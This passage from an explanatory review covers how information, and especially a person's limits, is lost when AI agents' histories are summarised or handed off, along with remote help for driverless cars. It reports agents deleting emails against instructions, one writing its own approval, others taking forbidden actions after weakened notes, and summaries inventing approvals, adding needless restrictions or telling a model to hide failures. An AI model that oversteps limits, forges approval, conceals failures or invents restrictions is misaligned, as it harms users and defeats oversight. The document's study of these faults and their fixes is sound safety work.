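Tessler's chains of people may have done better because their task was easier. Each player had two lives, and the typical message had six sentences by the end. Everyone played the same levels, so specific advice was useful. People also know something about keys, doors and monsters before they start. Liu's models lost almost nothing in worlds they could learn in two lives, so the two experiments may not conflict.

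The evidence that people lose nothing is also weaker than it looks. Tessler and colleagues took their lone players from an earlier experiment with different pay, and note that unlimited lives may have made those players more willing to explore. The 0.87 correlation across games between learning in chains and learning in individuals shows only that the same games were hard for both. People can play a version of Liu's worlds, so someone could make the comparison directly.

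In Liu's invented world, the note is the only record of the earlier work, but real work usually leaves more behind. A programmer's successor can open the files and run the tests again, and a nurse can look at the patient. Liu also left out some difficulties of real work, where the goal may change halfway and nobody can list in advance every fact that a perfect note should contain. The experiment is good evidence about why notes fail, but it can't show how much information an agent would lose on an ordinary software project, and Liu doesn't claim that it does.

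The loss may be small for programming. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their histories compacted after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84.4% to 82.4%, while Claude's hardly changed (70.0% to 70.2%). On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.3 points and Claude gained 4.6.

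That is far more compaction than in any of Liu's chains, yet it did much less harm. This is probably because the agent got the original task again each time and its edited files stayed on disk, so the summary needed to include less. If the summary left out why a test had failed, the agent could run the test again.

### Switching models in the middle of a job

Developers sometimes hand work to another model before the context window is full, to save money or to rescue a job that is going badly. They start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one if progress is poor, or have the strong model do the difficult part and a cheap one finish. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on SWE-bench Verified with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol.

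The new model always received the files as the old one had left them. Depending on the arrangement, it also received the full history, a summary, or neither. The table shows how much of the gap in success rate between the two models each arrangement closed, where 0% is the cheaper model's rate and 100% is the stronger model's.

| History passed on | Claude, stronger model takes over | GPT, stronger model takes over | Claude, cheaper model takes over | GPT, cheaper model takes over |
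|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the sender | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| None, only the files | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model did better when it didn't receive the weaker model's history, but a weaker model did worse without the history from a stronger one. The history contains the sender's ideas about the problem as well as its findings, and a strong model may adopt bad ideas that it would not have had itself. An anaesthetist who is new to a case may help for the same reason. A weak model needs the guidance. Without it, the cheaper models took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as they did with a summary.

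Part of the difference could come from wording. When the stronger model got the full history, it wasn't told that another model had produced it, so it may have treated the mistakes as its own. When it got no history, it received a message saying that a previous agent had worked on the task. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol got a similar message with the summary and closed only 40% of the gap. The advantage for Claude is also small (72% of problems solved against 69%), and Ganz and colleagues ran each arrangement once per problem.

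Passing on the full history is also expensive. Switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per problem. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the discarded work, and solved more problems, judging by Opus's results when it worked alone. For the GPT pair, switching cost less than using Sol from the start ($0.36 against $0.47).

Other kinds of work gave different results. In a test of difficult web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 96% of the gap when given the full history, perhaps because that history was mostly evidence from web pages. But the switch cost more than starting again.

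The information a receiving agent needs also depends on the work left to do. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) points out that an agent looking for faulty code needs a file path, while one reporting on an operation needs to know whether the operation is complete. A correct note may not be enough, because models sometimes repeated a step that the note marked as done.

### When several agents beat one

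If a handoff note always loses some information and a new agent brings no advantage, one agent should do the whole job. But language models often make more mistakes as their context windows fill, which is a reason to split the job. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. It uses "handoff tax" to mean the information lost at a handoff between agents that run on the same model. Ganz and colleagues use the term differently.

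The model assumes that a job is a series of steps, that it succeeds only if every step does, and that steps fail independently. It also assumes that adding text to the context window never makes a step more reliable, and that a note's only advantage over the full record is that it is shorter. Finally, it assumes that every handoff carries the same penalty and that the amount of thinking per step is the same whether one agent or several do the job.

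Anchan and Sen measure the risk of a step as −log(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the probability that it fails. For small risks this is close to *ε*, and you can add the risks of successive steps. In the simplest case, a step's risk rises by *λ* for each token in the window. Each step adds *k* tokens, a note has *s* tokens, and each handoff adds a risk of *h*.

Compare one agent with a chain in which a new agent takes each step. By step *t*, the single agent is carrying *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* more tokens than a fresh agent would, so its extra risk is *λ* times that number. Adding this up over a job of *L* steps and comparing it with the cost of *L* − 1 handoffs shows that the chain wins when

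*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*).

Suppose an agent is checking a ledger, each transaction adds 400 tokens, a note has 300 tokens, *λ* is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a chain should handle longer ones. On a long ledger, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/*λk*), so handing over after every four or five transactions is better than handing over after each one. If the length of the text doesn't affect accuracy, *λ* is zero and one agent is always at least as good as a chain.

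The team then tested the idea on real ledger tasks with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Its failure rate per step rose from 3% with under 2,000 tokens in its context window to 71% with more than 36,000. From such measurements they calculated that a chain of agents handling five transactions each should outperform a single agent on tasks of 10 or more transactions. The chain did better at all three lengths they tested. It got the final balance right 64% of the time with 20 transactions, compared with 49% for the single agent, 18% compared with 4% with 50 transactions, and 10% compared with 0% with 100.

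All three lengths were beyond the predicted crossover, so the test doesn't show where the crossover lies. Anchan and Sen also settled on their method of analysis after the runs were complete, so this is less of a prediction than it appears. A stronger model would probably lose less accuracy as its context window fills, and could then work alone for longer.

The assumption that every handoff carries the same penalty is reasonable for a ledger, where the sender knows that the receiver needs the balance, the amounts on hold and the latest transactions. Anchan and Sen also discuss an extreme case, in which Meyerson and colleagues had agents solve a million-step disk puzzle without an error. Each agent passed on the exact position of every disk, so no information could be lost. In Liu's worlds, the sender doesn't yet know what matters and may leave out something the receiver will need. The model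 doesn't account for that kind of loss.

### Details that never reach a sub-agent

Many systems split work between agents from the start. One agent, the orchestrator, deals with the user and writes instructions for sub-agents, which receive no other part of the conversation. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used such a system to test whether models could build AI tools for simulated businesses. The orchestrator had the exact name of the field where uploaded files would arrive, "file_data", and the coding sub-agent needed it.

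In 29 of 292 builds (10%), no instruction to a sub-agent contained the name of the input field. In one case, the tool had to check contracts for violations of company policy. The orchestrator told the sub-agent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input", so the sub-agent guessed some field names and the finished tool never read any contract text. Builds of the contract checker with this fault scored an average of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

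The 10% is a lower bound on lost details, because Srivastava and colleagues could check only whether names appeared in the text. A missing business rule would be much harder to spot. The 10% is also an average, and loss rates varied widely. The rate was 23% on the three of seven tasks that involved uploaded files. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost it in 7 and GPT-OSS-120B in 8. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file, so that no agent has to copy the name.

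In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems in which several agents worked together, and their collection grew to more than 1,600 annotated logs. They described 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32% of failures, according to the summary *multi agent systems fail like organizations*. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that share is now mainly of historical interest.

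*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri's view that better models alone would not fix these problems. Results from Opus 5 and Kimi K3 suggest that better models help a great deal with simple details such as a field name, but Liu's results support Cemri's view for knowledge an agent is still working out. The 2025 systems also let their agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some failures on Cemri's list, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context, but that new ones appear when agents hold private information for different people.

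### Full record, note or both

Passing on the full record loses the least information, and in Liu's worlds it worked as well as keeping the same agent. But the model has to process the record again at every step. On Anchan and Sen's longest ledgers, the single agent that carried everything read about 2 million tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the chain. A weaker model's mistakes in the full record can also mislead a stronger model, and the record of a long job may not fit in the context window.

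Notes are much cheaper. Belcak and colleagues estimate that frequent compacting made long tasks 2 to 9 times cheaper to run. Notes work well when the sender knows what matters and the receiver can inspect the work, but they are a poor choice for an investigation in which nobody has found the answer yet, especially if each note is based on the previous one.

Liu recommends keeping the record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next note. Liu says this requires storage, but it also requires more reading. Over eight lives, a writer who rereads the whole record each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 lives' worth of text instead of 8. On a job that lasts for days, the record would also become too long for the writer's context window.

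Belcak and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, which is to save the history as a file that the agent can search. This should work well for a forgotten fact, such as an error message from the day before. It may work less well for a pattern that nobody has noticed, because the agent wouldn't know what to search for. If developers can't keep the record, Liu's results suggest that a longer note would help more than more elaborate instructions.

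Developers should put exact details in files, whatever else they choose. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, agents pass on work only through files with a fixed layout, which an engineer approves before the next agent starts. The agent that runs the simulation receives the approved plan but not the original description of the problem. This keeps its context short, but it doesn't receive any requirement the plan omits. The structured notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment combine the two approaches. A program lists the changed files and the latest test result, and the outgoing agent adds its diagnosis and a suggested next step.

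An agent should also copy constraints word for word, because summarising can turn a ban into a suggestion, as Sun and colleagues found in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*.

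## Keeping a person's limits in force after an AI agent's history is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her email. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident on his blog. She had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent ran commands to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini.

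Yue wrote that the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because her posts don't include the summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email in her other accounts, so a summary could easily have described the whole job as clearing out old email. The lost instruction doesn't explain why her messages failed to stop the agent, since she sent them after the deletions had begun.

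Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it reportedly tried to delete some. Yue's post had nearly 10 million views within two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The post led Wang and colleagues to test her explanation.

### The inbox experiment

Wang's team gave an agent a simulated inbox of 460 emails. They asked it to review them all and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had a working delete command. Once its history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A script then told the agent to continue, using one of five wordings. None of them gave permission to delete anything.

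The agent deleted nothing before its history was summarised. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the limit (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). This difference fits Yue's explanation.

When the script repeated the limit in its first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13 of 100, which is still high for an instruction the agent had just received. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have contributed here too, because at least one had changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails. A reminder to wait conflicts with that description but does not correct it.

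These numbers are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times with different wording. Five of the 20 summaries kept the limit. The finding of no violations before compaction is also based on only 20 runs. If the agent broke the limit in one run out of ten on average, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no violations in 20 runs.

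### Why the goal survives and the limit doesn't

Compaction prompts are designed to keep whatever will help the agent carry on. Anthropic's standard prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." An instruction to wait doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, and it leaves no trace in the work while the agent obeys it. An email agent that forgets which messages it has read can list the inbox again, and a programming agent can reopen its files, but the instruction to wait may exist only in the conversation.

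In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Jeanne Salle and colleagues hypothesise that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and leaves out limits because it can continue without them, though not correctly. Their compaction prompt requested constraints that should persist, but the models still left many out.

The summary hardly gets longer as the history grows, so it also has less room for any single sentence. In Wang's tool-use tests, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt wrote about 530 tokens to summarise a history of 10,000 tokens and about 630 to summarise one of 100,000. Retention of constraints reached about 90% with the short histories. With the long ones, this combination of model and prompt kept 36%, and the other open-weight models did worse.

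### Why one study found 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues found that compaction kept 17% of constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found that it kept about 81% in real coding sessions. The two teams tested different models and used different constraints, placed at different points in the conversation.

Wang's team wrote 15 constraints. Some limited what the agent could do, for example by letting it draft emails but leaving the user to send them. Others were preferences, such as using metric units. The team put one constraint into the first user message of a long history, compacted the history and had another model check whether the constraint was still there.

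| Method of compaction | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete the less important words (LLMLingua-2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
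| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% is the plain average of these 24 figures, including those for two methods that don't write a summary and lose practically everything. GPT-5.4 mini kept 50% on average, even though its histories were more than twice as long as the others.

Salle's team studied 44 sessions of people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before the session history was compacted into a summary, then checked the next summary for them. A second model, applying a stricter standard to the same summaries, rated about 75% of the constraints as kept.

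Much of the gap comes from what each team counted as a constraint. More than a third of Salle's were feature requirements, such as a button the user wanted, and compaction lost only 6.2% of those. It lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of exclusions, meaning things the agent must leave alone. None of Wang's constraints changed the goal of the task, so they were more like the last two groups. It is therefore fairer to compare Wang's 17% with the roughly 64% of constraints that survived in those two groups.

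Much of the remaining variation depends on which model writes the summary. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, stay off the internet and write original code. With the same prompt and rules, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules on average, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. All three models are now several versions old, and newer ones may do better.

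Whether a constraint survives also depends on where it was stated. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang's main test put constraints in the first message, the worst of these positions, whereas people in real sessions state them at any point and sometimes repeat them.

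Many of Wang's histories were also artificial, because the team joined separate conversations on similar topics to make them long enough. A summariser might reasonably treat a preference from 100 conversations ago as out of date. But this can't be the main reason constraints were lost, because none of the compaction methods the team tried kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real programming jobs.

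Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarisation, but not enough to make the summary safe to rely on. In one comparison, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating the constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, with little further gain after about 30.

Repeated compaction probably causes more rules to be lost, much as Liu's chains of agents lost what they had learned through repeated summarising. In the program-rebuilding runs, the first summary lacked an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Part of this increase arises because the GPT models compacted far more often than Claude, so most of the later summaries came from models that had dropped more rules from the start.

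### Why test scores miss the loss

An agent can lose its rules and still do well on a benchmark. Salle's team ran agents on three kinds of long job: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They set compaction to start at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per job at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on the research papers when it compacted earliest and about 0.60 when it compacted later.

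The team used only three papers and two programs, so it could have missed a small effect, and the results for training models varied too much to be useful. The main finding is still easy to explain, because the agents' work stayed on disk, as in the programming tests by Belcak and colleagues, and they could recover most of what a summary left out. Scores for the rebuilt programs measured whether they worked, which doesn't depend on the agents remembering to stay off the internet.

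An agent that loses a rule doesn't always break it. In the coding sessions, half the constraints that summaries dropped never came up again. Of those that did, agents violated 29% (7 of 24), compared with 19% of the constraints that summaries kept (26 of 137). The difference could be due to chance. In the program-rebuilding runs, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly broke rules before the first compaction, so losing a rule in a summary can't have caused those violations.

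Losing the limit did much more harm in the inbox experiment, probably because the limit ruled out the obvious next step. An agent clearing out an inbox will tend to delete emails unless something stops it, whereas an agent told to leave the payment system alone may never have had a reason to open it.

### Limits that are mentioned but no longer stop anything

A summary can also mention a limit without presenting it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to send a document to an outsider before a deadline. One agent reviews the request and notes that sharing the document requires a security review, that the approval is missing and that the safe alternative is to ask for it. The handoff note then describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after". The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but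 sends the document anyway.

Sun's team ran 1,296 cases of this kind. In every case, the reviewing agent had correctly identified the reason to stop. The second agent, which chose the action, saw the note but not the company's full rules. The table shows how often the note weakened or omitted the stop, and how often the second agent then chose a forbidden action.

| What happened to the stop in the note | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
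|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left for the receiver to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Replaced by an earlier, similar approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated claims of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Compressed several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed, but with fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged nearly every note, but notes that left the receiver to sort out the approval led to about twice as many forbidden actions as the other notes. The sender of such a note may think the approval is being handled, while the receiver sees no clear order to stop.

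These rates don't show how often agents do this in practice, because the cases were invented and the researchers deliberately put the models writing the notes under these pressures. The researchers also told the second agent to trust the note and not to treat a caveat as an obstacle, so a stop that the note had weakened to a caveat was likely to fail.

Sun's team tested repairs on 64 damaged notes, running each note twice with different agents. With the notes unrepaired, the agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring all four parts of the constraint (the stop, the condition for lifting it, the person who can settle that and the permitted alternative) cut this to zero. The explicit stop mattered most, since the rate was 7% when only the stop was missing and still zero when any one of the other parts was missing.

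In a separate test, restoring only the stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the condition cut it to 73.4%. So a note saying "Do not send" is much safer than one saying "Security approval pending", even though the second explains more.

Telling the second agent to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6% with a mild instruction and to zero with a strict one. But this did not improve the notes, and another agent could still read them without being told to check.

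### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

Summaries can add information as well as lose it. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked nearly 27,000 entries in summaries that OpenClaw's compactor had written while an agent worked on tasks in simulated apps. They looked for a source for each entry, either in the previous summary or in what the agent's tools had returned. They found none for about 18% of entries. The share was 3% for exact details such as names and numbers, 11% for constraints and 68% for open tasks. Their checking model tended to miss sources, so these figures are probably too high.

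Entries without a source were correct almost as often as those with one (91% against 92%). A list of next steps, for example, may have no source because the summariser had to write it. But after compaction, the agent has no way to distinguish facts from the summariser's own plans.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following an entry in its summary, and only four of those entries had support. For example, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the friend the film list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Agents presumably follow their summaries in successful runs too, so these 29 failures don't show how much risk an unsupported entry adds.

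A summary that reports a false approval is more worrying than one that muddles a plan. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Wenhui Chu gave two small open-weight models simulated office jobs with a ledger of exactly which actions needed permission. The ledger contradicted an approval reported in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. In one job, someone approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary reported the approval with a condition attached, but left out the withdrawal. The model renamed the folder in two of the four runs that started from this summary, and in none of the four where Chu replaced the false sentence with filler.

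In two sets of tests, removing the false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu decided to combine those sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. The source of the false approvals is clearer. Of 42 summaries with a false approval in the main test jobs, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn. Another 21 followed a remark from someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval".

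Invented restrictions were somewhat more common, at 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries. They mostly waste time, because the agent asks for permission it doesn't need. Many seem to have started with a vague line in the agent's standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced that line with one that limited approval to actions for which the rules or the user's request required it. On new jobs, invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries, while requests for necessary approvals hardly changed. The new wording works only if somebody has written down every approval the job requires.

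Larger models make such mistakes too. Chu cites OpenAI's account of a model in training that obeyed restrictions it had invented in its own earlier summary. In another OpenAI report, summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's training summaries and 0.27% of another's.

Min and Chen's remedy deletes every entry that has no source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points. But the filter could also delete a limit such as Yue's, whose only source is a user message. In their tests, the user's request stayed in view after compaction, so the summary didn't have to repeat it. They note that in a longer conversation, the filter would have to count earlier user messages as sources.

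### Storing limits separately and enforcing them

It is safer to store limits separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which they then added below the finished summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints, depending on the setting. Asking the summariser to preserve every constraint worked much less well, keeping at most 38% in the chat histories, compared with 90% for the list.

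Putting a constraint right after the summary can work better than keeping the full history. In a test with six constraints and working tools, gpt-oss-120b complied 73% of the time with the full history, 32% after ordinary compaction and almost 100% when the constraint came directly after the summary. It complied by chance 28% of the time when it was never given the constraint, so ordinary compaction was nearly as bad as leaving the constraint out. Even with the full history, the model could easily miss an instruction given 100,000 tokens earlier.

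The list was weakest where mistakes are likely to be most serious. It missed 12% of limits on what the agent may do, compared with 3% of preferences. A developer could let users see the list and correct it. For an important limit, the entry should have all the parts that Sun's team restored. Yue's might have looked like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "Don't action until I tell you to" |
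| Status | In force for all archiving and deleting in this inbox |
| Who can lift it | Yue, in a message of her own |
| Permitted meanwhile | Read the emails and list suggestions |

A developer can then handle limits as follows.

1. Save each limit word for word when the person states it, in a file that compaction doesn't touch. By the time the context window fills, the instruction may be hundreds of messages back.
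2. When someone lifts or changes a limit, or withdraws an approval, update its status and record who did it and when. A list that only grows will eventually block work the person has since allowed.
3. Give the agent the current list after every compaction, below the summary, and give it to any other agent that takes over part of the job. If the summary and the list disagree, the list takes priority.
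4. For actions that are hard to undo, have the software refuse until the right person has approved them.

The last step is necessary because an agent can read a limit and still ignore it, as it did in the 13 sessions with a reminder. The delete command in that experiment needed no separate approval. A developer could give the agent read-only access while it makes suggestions, or block deletion until the user has approved a particular set of emails. Otherwise the agent can still act against the limit, just as operators on Piper Alpha started the pump even though the suspended permit was on file.

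The approval should reach the software directly from the person, since an agent can write its own approval or repeat one that somebody has withdrawn. Asking about every email would be tedious, and people may start approving without looking, so it makes more sense to approve a whole list at once and check only the riskiest actions individually. Software can't enforce every instruction this way. A preference for metric units, for example, still depends on the model following it. The person also needs a stop control that works wherever she is.

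After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved a new rule in its memory, to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." A saved rule is more likely to survive compaction than one stated only in the conversation, but the agent could still use the delete command without her approval.

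## Handing an AI agent's work back to a person

Summer Yue had to take her inbox back from an agent in the middle of a deletion, without knowing how much it had already deleted or why it had ignored her. Most handoffs are calmer and happen when an agent finishes a job and someone checks it, or when it gets stuck and asks for help. In either case, the designers must decide when the agent should call a person, what that person must see, and who is responsible for the work while the person catches up.

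The evidence about people suggests that if an AI agent hands work back late, the person taking over will probably act before understanding the problem, like a driver who swerves without checking the next lane. She will tend to accept the agent's description of the problem, as the supervisors at Buncefield accepted each other's. She may also be blamed for decisions she never saw.

Driverless cars are the best real example, because their makers employ people to help the cars remotely. Most public information comes from the companies and accident investigators, so it shows how these requests for help can go wrong but not how often.

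### When the agent should call

An agent that lacks information may guess instead of asking. *MarkovSim*, the system for engineering simulations, was built partly to prevent this. In the paper's example, a language model asked to simulate a cube under compression immediately wrote a 193-line script, choosing the cube's size, its material and the amount of compression itself. MarkovSim's first agent answered the same request with questions about all three. Asking at this point saves the most rework, because nobody has built anything on a guess yet.

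Once work is under way, MarkovSim's agent calls the engineer if it is uncertain, if a decision has serious consequences, or if a step still fails after a fixed number of attempts. Counting failed attempts is the most dependable trigger because the other two rely on the model's own judgement, and a model that is confident but wrong won't call the engineer.

An agent should also ask for help while it still has time to wait for an answer. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, wrote to Markey that its cars ask for advice in ambiguous situations even when they could carry on without it. An answer takes seconds on average, and the software usually resolves the situation before one arrives.

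Frequent requests for human help are a sensible precaution for one self-driving car, but across a fleet they can overwhelm the people who answer them. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat junctions with dark lights as all-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the power cut, and a spike in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor said he had also heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles.

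A queue can build up quickly when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. As a rough calculation, if each request takes a helper 20 seconds, they can answer 210 a minute, so if 400 cars ask at once, the last one waits about two minutes. A company that staffs for average demand will be short of helpers whenever one event affects many cars. The same would happen to a company with hundreds of office agents if they all lost access to the same database.

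Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because the cars were all missing the same fact, which one message to the whole fleet can supply.

### What a remote helper sees and decides

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a helper can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. Rewinding is especially useful because the helper joins partway through a situation and can't ask the car open questions about how it began.

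The car usually sends a specific question, such as which lane the traffic cones close. The helper can answer it, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to follow a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with takeover requests, because nobody has to regain control of a moving car within seconds. Tesla goes further and lets its helpers drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, though they can start only when the car is stationary, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

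All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their helpers step in. Waymo's public figures give a loose upper limit on the time its helpers spend per ride. With seventy helpers on duty at all times, they work 11,760 hours a week across 400,000 rides, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. That could still mean several short questions on every ride or a long one on a few rides.

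### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, then sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause.

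The helper may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too fast. Four other cars had driven past the bus before the helper answered, which may have made it look as if the bus wasn't loading. The question also had two parts, so "No" could mean the vehicle was not a school bus or its signals were off. A question such as "Are the stop arms out?" would have directed the helper to the fact that mattered.

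A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. The car could therefore have required more evidence to move than to stay put, such as a second helper's agreement.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and it does, at least for this kind of advice. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in it because its sensors detect the cyclist. But the car requested help with the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Other AI agents are also least able to check a person's answers when they most need help.

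Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame. A slow connection seems unlikely because the helper was in Michigan, signals between Waymo's American centres and its cars typically take about 0.15 seconds each way, and the bus was standing still. The concern in the report about Waymo's helpers in the Philippines, who hold local licences, is also less relevant to this case because the helper was in Michigan.

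One helper's mistake doesn't explain the wider problem of Waymo cars passing school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses after first slowing or stopping. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of that fix in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The number of incidents that involved a helper is not public. Markey asked Waymo for details of any incident to which remote assistance contributed, but Waymo declined, calling them confidential.

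Waymo judges helpers on accuracy and speed. After a mistake, a helper immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to work. Retraining is reasonable, but it won't help if the fault lies in the question or the video. Investigators need the exact question and video the helper saw, as well as the answer. Otherwise, the helper is likely to take the blame for a decision that the car's designers largely shaped.

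### Who is responsible in the meantime

Waymo says its software is responsible for the driving before, during and after a call to a human helper. This rule is clear, and it works as long as the car can wait safely. Other duties still pass to the helper. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, a helper called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

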